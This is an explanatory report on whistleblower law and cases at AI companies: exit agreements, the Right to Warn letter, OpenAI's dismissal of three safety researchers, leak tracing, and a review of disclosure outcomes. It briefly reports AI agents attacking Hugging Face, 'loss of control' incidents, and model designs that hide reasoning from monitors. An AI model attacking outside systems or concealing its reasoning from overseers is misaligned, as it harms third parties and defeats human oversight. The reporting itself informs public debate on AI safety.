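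Under those tests, she must reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true, and she can't act for personal gain, which rules out selling her story to a newspaper. Going public must also be reasonable in all the circumstances. Finally, she must have raised the matter with her employer or the regulator, or reasonably expect that doing so would lead to punishment. If no listed regulator covers the subject, she can instead show that she expected her employer to hide or destroy the evidence. She can skip this last test if the failure is "exceptionally serious", but she must still meet the others. A model that could help someone cause an epidemic might qualify, but she wouldn't know whether a tribunal agreed until after she had gone public.

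English judges have also allowed the press to publish test data over a company's objection. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former technicians had given the *Daily Express* internal documents that raised doubts about the accuracy of a breath-testing machine police were using to prosecute drivers. The manufacturer got an injunction for breach of confidence, but the Court of Appeal lifted it because the public had a serious interest in knowing whether the machine might cause wrongful convictions. The judges didn't require proof that the company had done anything wrong. An AI scientist could cite the case to argue that her results should be public, but it concerned an injunction, and she would still need the Employment Rights Act to protect her job.

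The table compares the protection an AI company's employee would have in each place in December 2026. It leaves out the separate rules for federal contractors and classified evidence.

| Jurisdiction | May the evidence go to a regulator? | May the finding go to the public? |
|---|---|---|
| US federal law | Yes, in confidence, to report a suspected violation of law; protection from dismissal depends on the subject, such as securities fraud | No general protection |
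| California | Yes, for violations; for a danger alone, only from a covered employee who reports a catastrophic risk | No protection under SB 53 or section 1102.5 |
| New York | Yes, for violations and for substantial and specific dangers, normally after telling the employer | No protection under section 740 |
| Illinois | Yes, for violations and for substantial and specific dangers | No protection under the Whistleblower Act |
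| US federal law if S.1792 passes | Yes, for federal violations and for poor responses to substantial and specific dangers; trade secret immunity would still require a suspected violation | No protection |
| European Union | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act, including necessary trade secrets | Yes, if an authority has failed to act, the danger is imminent or manifest, or reporting would be unsafe or futile |
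| United Kingdom | Yes, if a listed regulator covers the subject | Yes, if the disclosure passes the stricter tests |

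## AI company staff who disclosed or spoke without approval

Most leading AI companies are American, and the US whistleblower laws that cover their staff protect reports to officials but generally not statements to the public. Some employees have spoken publicly anyway. Most gave only their own judgement, but a few released internal documents. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers who had allegedly mishandled confidential information when dealing with outsiders.

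### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams, where he worked mainly as a forecaster. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most intellectual work). He published no internal evidence for this judgement.

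OpenAI expected departing staff to sign an agreement that forbade them from ever criticising the company or from revealing that the agreement existed. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* recounts that anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. News outlets estimated his stake at $1.7 million to $2 million, and he said it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

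By refusing, he kept his right to criticise OpenAI, but he had signed a separate confidentiality agreement when he joined. He could therefore say he distrusted the company but couldn't publish secret evidence to support his view. He also admitted he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say.

Journalists could check OpenAI's exit agreements, and Vox published an investigation of them on 17 May 2024. The next day, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI wouldn't cancel any former employee's earned equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known about the provisions that threatened it. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those provisions.

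OpenAI told former staff that it had never cancelled such equity, so Kokotajlo apparently kept his. It also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit terms and promised to release former staff who had already signed it, unless OpenAI had also agreed not to disparage them. Anthropic removed a similar clause from its severance agreements. More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's version, but only five have publicly confirmed their release, though the others may have had no reason to announce theirs.

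A contract is much easier to expose than a safety test because it contains nothing hazardous and a reporter can understand it without training in biology. Kokotajlo's refusal helped change what AI companies ask their staff to sign, but it gave the public no new evidence about any model.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve others published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories warned of dangers ranging from misinformation to human extinction, and argued that confidentiality agreements prevented them from telling the public what they knew.

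They made four requests of AI companies, which have had mixed results:

| Request | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Don't forbid criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding earned equity | OpenAI and Anthropic dropped the clauses from their standard exit terms; Google DeepMind left lifetime clauses in existing British contracts |
| Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation | OpenAI had opened an anonymous line shortly before the letter; SB 53 now requires large developers in California to have an internal one |
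| Support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets | Staff at several companies criticise their employers in public, but OpenAI's dismissals have reportedly frightened some of them |
| Don't retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed | OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy still lists media leaks as misconduct |

The fourth request would be the most useful to the scientist with forty transcripts. The signatories accepted that staff should first use any adequate internal process and never release more confidential information than necessary. Their proposal resembles the European Union's rule on public disclosure but depends on a company's promise instead of a statute.

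Critics complained that the letter contained few details. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) pointed out that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying *New York Times* article was that some OpenAI employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but later told the newspaper that it had tested the model in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI.

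Readers of the letter learned that thirteen insiders were worried, but not how dangerous OpenAI's models were. Platformer acknowledged that the signatories' agreements might explain why they said so little, which is a fair defence because the letter was mainly about those agreements. The Bing complaint was more useful because it named a product and an omission, so a reporter could ask Microsoft about it and get an answer.

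The seven people who signed their names don't seem to have faced serious consequences. Six had already left the companies they were criticising. The seventh, Neel Nanda, still leads a team at Google DeepMind, and two of the former OpenAI employees now work at Anthropic. None of them had revealed technical secrets, which probably helped.

That July, five US senators asked OpenAI to explain how it treats staff who raise concerns. In their letter, posted on Senator Schatz's website, they noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to have strict rules against retaliation and asked whether the company followed such rules itself.

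### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned publicly in September 2026. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing to build more powerful AI without acting responsibly, and warned that people could lose control of the technology. Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger called him "correct", according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

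Test results couldn't settle a forecast like that. But Coxon had been alarmed partly by METR's public report on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. He told The Wall Street Journal that the report was a shocking moment for him, in an article that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Readers couldn't check what he had seen inside Anthropic, but they could read the report and decide whether it justified his conclusion. The 2024 letter hadn't allowed them to do that.

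Politicians who rarely discussed AI responded within days. Several Democratic senators called for new rules, and Republican Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session of Congress on the subject. Anthropic replied that it would keep testing its models aggressively and was interested in working with other companies on the pace of new releases. Dario Amodei and Sam Altman soon endorsed slowing the most advanced research.

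Coxon probably deserves some of the credit, but it's hard to say how much. California's governor signed a law on independent AI auditors that same week, but legislators had already passed it. Senator Josh Hawley's inquiry to OpenAI concerned the Hugging Face attack, which would have worried Congress even if Coxon had stayed in his job.

Coxon said he was leaving the AI industry. He reportedly left before his equity vested, giving up a potentially large sum of money. He disclosed no restricted data.

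### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

That autumn, some Google DeepMind employees in Britain discovered they had promised never to criticise Google, even after leaving. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC on 21 October that she had resigned over Google's work with the American and Israeli militaries. She said her contract in principle forbade such criticism for life, and that people were afraid of retaliation. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had resigned earlier that month for similar reasons, posted the clause online the same day.

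Kirsch had signed the clause in 2024 as part of a confidentiality agreement. He complained that it had no exception for protected disclosures. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that he had formally raised the problem in September without result. After Liguori's interview, current staff checked their contracts, and dozens discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform. Some posted an emoji reading "1984", a reference to George Orwell's novel.

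On 30 October, a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce the clause against people who leave. A spokesperson said on 3 November that Google had changed its terms for new hires, so that the ban on disparaging the company applies only while they work there. Google did not say whether it would amend existing contracts, although employees told The Washington Post that it should, as NDTV also reports.

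Existing staff still have reason to want an amendment. Section 43J already voids the clause where it would block a protected disclosure, but a moral objection to military contracts may not qualify as one. If Google later went back on its promise, a former employee might persuade a court to enforce it, but she would first have to risk being sued. One employee doubted that the clause was enforceable and thought its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

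After Kirsch published the clause's wording, other employees could compare it with their own contracts, and Google made two concessions within two weeks. By then, Kirsch and Liguori had both quit over military work rather than the clause.

### Frances Haugen and internal documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager at Facebook, gave outsiders much more to examine than any of these employees did. Before she left in 2021, she copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. She gave them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Congress and *The Wall Street Journal*, which began publishing articles about them that September.

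According to one slide, Instagram, which Facebook owned, made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook responded by releasing two of the presentations with its own comments. It argued that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and that the research couldn't support estimates for teenagers in general. Readers could judge the company's explanation against the slides. If Haugen had only said that Facebook knew Instagram was harmful, the company could have denied it.

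Facebook paused its plans for a children's version of Instagram that month. AIWI also credits Haugen's testimony with directly shaping the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. This probably overstates her influence, because officials in Brussels and London had published drafts of both laws before she went public. Her evidence did give legislators better arguments for strict rules.

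Haugen left Facebook before she revealed her name, and the company does not appear to have sued her. An AI evaluator who did the same might be sued. The legal protection for reports to the SEC doesn't clearly extend to giving the same documents to a newspaper, and a former employer could claim that the evaluator had taken trade secrets.

Some documents are also harder for a reporter to handle than others. Haugen's slides could embarrass Facebook, but nobody could use them to make a weapon. A reporter who received the forty transcripts would have to store them securely, find a biologist to interpret them, and decide which passages were safe to print. A planning document would be easier to handle. In August 2025, Reuters published details of a 200-page Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document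 was genuine and removed the passages, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about the problem.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three researchers for allegedly giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. According to Common Dreams, OpenAI first said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company.

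Korbak and Balesni specialised in reading the written reasoning that many AI models produce before they answer, which can show when a model is planning to misbehave. During the summer, some AI researchers discussed new designs in which models would write down less of this reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni wrote a similar proposal inside OpenAI. He says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets.

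Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, so Korbak spoke to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but its reasoning less visible. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, the company fired all three.

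The researchers say that OpenAI gave them different reasons:

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI reportedly gave | Researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he had communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job, and disappearing messages are a common security practice |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed sensitive details first |
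| Wang | Repeatedly opening an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened a sensitive message by mistake, and reported it immediately |

OpenAI published a fuller defence on 9 October. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports its statement that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". In the rest of the statement, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI alleged a breach of trust that went beyond anything the researchers had described. It denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns and said it never fires anyone for doing so. A spokeswoman later said Signal wasn't approved but wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said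 OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which leaves Wang's dismissal especially hard to understand.

The three had written to OpenAI's safety committees the day before. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of the leak and warned that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Korbak wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) that he had received no written reason for his firing. He believed OpenAI had fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni thought the company had put its short-term interests ahead of safety, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

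Greenblatt denies giving The Information any confidential material. METR, which has since hired him, and Redwood Research, his former employer, both said they take confidentiality seriously.

Outsiders don't have enough evidence to decide whether this was misconduct, retaliation or some of each. In OpenAI's favour, 394 of its employees had signed a petition to slow AI development, so public dissent was clearly common there. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and glad that he could say so. In the researchers' favour, OpenAI hasn't said publicly what information they mishandled, and all three had been unusually prominent in pressing for stronger safety measures. Their prominence doesn't prove that OpenAI wanted to silence them, because people who work closely with outside safety groups have more reasons to criticise the company and more chances to break its confidentiality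 rules.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, observes that most outside commentators believed the researchers, but also accepts that OpenAI may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain itself. An independent person could read the investigation file and report whether it supports the company's account without printing any secrets. OpenAI could offer this without waiting for a lawsuit.

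The dispute resembles OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He knew what OpenAI accused him of sharing, so he could at least respond publicly.

Even if the three researchers had given an outside group evidence of danger, whistleblower law might not have protected them. METR and Redwood aren't on SB 53's list of protected recipients, and S.1792 wouldn't add them. A researcher who could show that OpenAI fired him for an internal warning might have a stronger claim, if he and the warning met SB 53's conditions.

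### What happened after the dismissals

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman on 29 October. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and gave it until 13 November to answer.

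According to The New York Times, two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives reportedly answered that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its 31 August letter replying to Congress. Lawmakers noticed the omission because of the newspaper's report, and could ask a specific question they wouldn't otherwise have known to ask.

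The three researchers had urged OpenAI to write clear rules for staff who work with outside safety groups. Anthropic announced one such rule in October, when it gave METR's staff access similar to an employee's. Under the rule, Anthropic employees should share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures (the internal designs of its models). That rule wouldn't necessarily have protected the OpenAI researchers, because OpenAI suspected them of discussing architectures, but they would have known what they couldn't share.

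On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi describes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind their conclusions, but can't ask for a cut just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the missing text affects its conclusions.

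Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its findings. Suppose an OpenAI scientist tells Apollo that her managers misread forty transcripts. Apollo could investigate and publish the result if it found the evidence itself. If it couldn't find that evidence, readers might learn that OpenAI had declined to confirm a statement without learning what the statement was.

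This arrangement is better than leaving employees to guess what they may say, but thezvi argues that it falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Former OpenAI safety researchers have also objected to the conditions.

That month, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta cited 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth and speed ahead of safety. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records, so officials may eventually see evidence that the public and the dismissed researchers can't obtain. A judge could still seal anything OpenAI proves is a trade secret.

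### Tracing leaks with an internal ChatGPT

Companies now have better tools for finding out who talked to a reporter. According to AIWI, insiders disclosed in February 2026 that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal Slack messages, emails and documents. The team used it to compare news articles with internal communications and identify which employees had been able to see the information in each article.

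Checking who knew the leaked facts can narrow the list of suspects but can't prove who spoke. Suppose an article contains three facts, the first known to 400 employees, the second to 60 and the third to 30, and only five people knew all three. One of those five may be the source, or several people may each have supplied one fact, in which case all five could be innocent.

Details such as the number of tests, the model version and the date of a meeting make an anonymous source's account easier to check, but each one also reduces the number of people who could have supplied it. The scientist is in an even worse position because only a handful of people have read her transcripts, so her company could suspect her without special software.

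AIWI regards the tool as a way to deter disclosure, and it probably does deter it. But companies also have ordinary reasons to investigate leaks. A competitor might be paying for secrets, and a company that made no effort to protect them could lose its trade secret rights. The danger is that investigators may treat a safety warning like a stolen design, because both first appear to them as leaked confidential information.

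### AIWI's case review

AIWI examined more than 70 cases of whistleblowing about AI safety and published 22 of them. Six concern named people or groups, including Kokotajlo with the Right to Warn signatories, Haugen, and Timnit Gebru of Google. In the other 16, insiders made anonymous disclosures through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. OpenAI accounts for six of these and xAI for five.

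One anonymous case resembles the scientist's situation. In April 2025, insiders reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests on its main models from months to days. They also said the company had tested earlier versions of the models rather than the ones it released. Readers couldn't see the tests, but OpenAI could have rebutted the claims by publishing the test dates and the exact versions tested.

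The consequences for the people named vary widely. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and received about £10,000, but he still can't find work. Three of the six people founded organisations that now try to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company they criticised.

AIWI found that every named case led to some change at the company, but these cases can't establish how often speaking out works. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, calls the record of pressure on AI companies, including objections from staff, "pretty remarkable" for the modest effort behind it, and he may be right.

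AIWI drew its cases from public sources, so it couldn't include people whose warnings never reached the public. It also hasn't reported what happened in the cases it examined but left out. If there were exactly 70 cases and all 22 published ones had led to changes, the overall success rate could be anywhere from 31% to 100%, depending on the other 48. The six named cases are famous, partly because something happened afterwards.

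The missing cases could make the true rate lower or higher. For example, if 1,000 employees raised concerns, companies might quietly fix 300 and ignore 650, while the other 50 reached the press. A study of only those 50 would miss the 650 failures and the 300 employees who succeeded without talking to a journalist.

A change that follows a disclosure may have another cause. Large technology companies often reorganise their safety teams and update their products, so "some form of company-level change" within a few years is an easy test to meet. AIWI didn't ask the companies to confirm its accounts, and they might have explained some of the changes differently. OpenAI may have six anonymous cases because reporters pay more attention to it or because its staff are more willing to talk to them, so the count doesn't prove that it is the most dangerous company or the worst employer.

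To measure success properly, a researcher would need a list of concerns compiled before anyone knew how they would turn out. A large developer's internal reporting channel should produce such a list, but the company has little reason to publish it. California's Attorney General will publish yearly totals under SB 53 but doesn't have to explain what came of each report.
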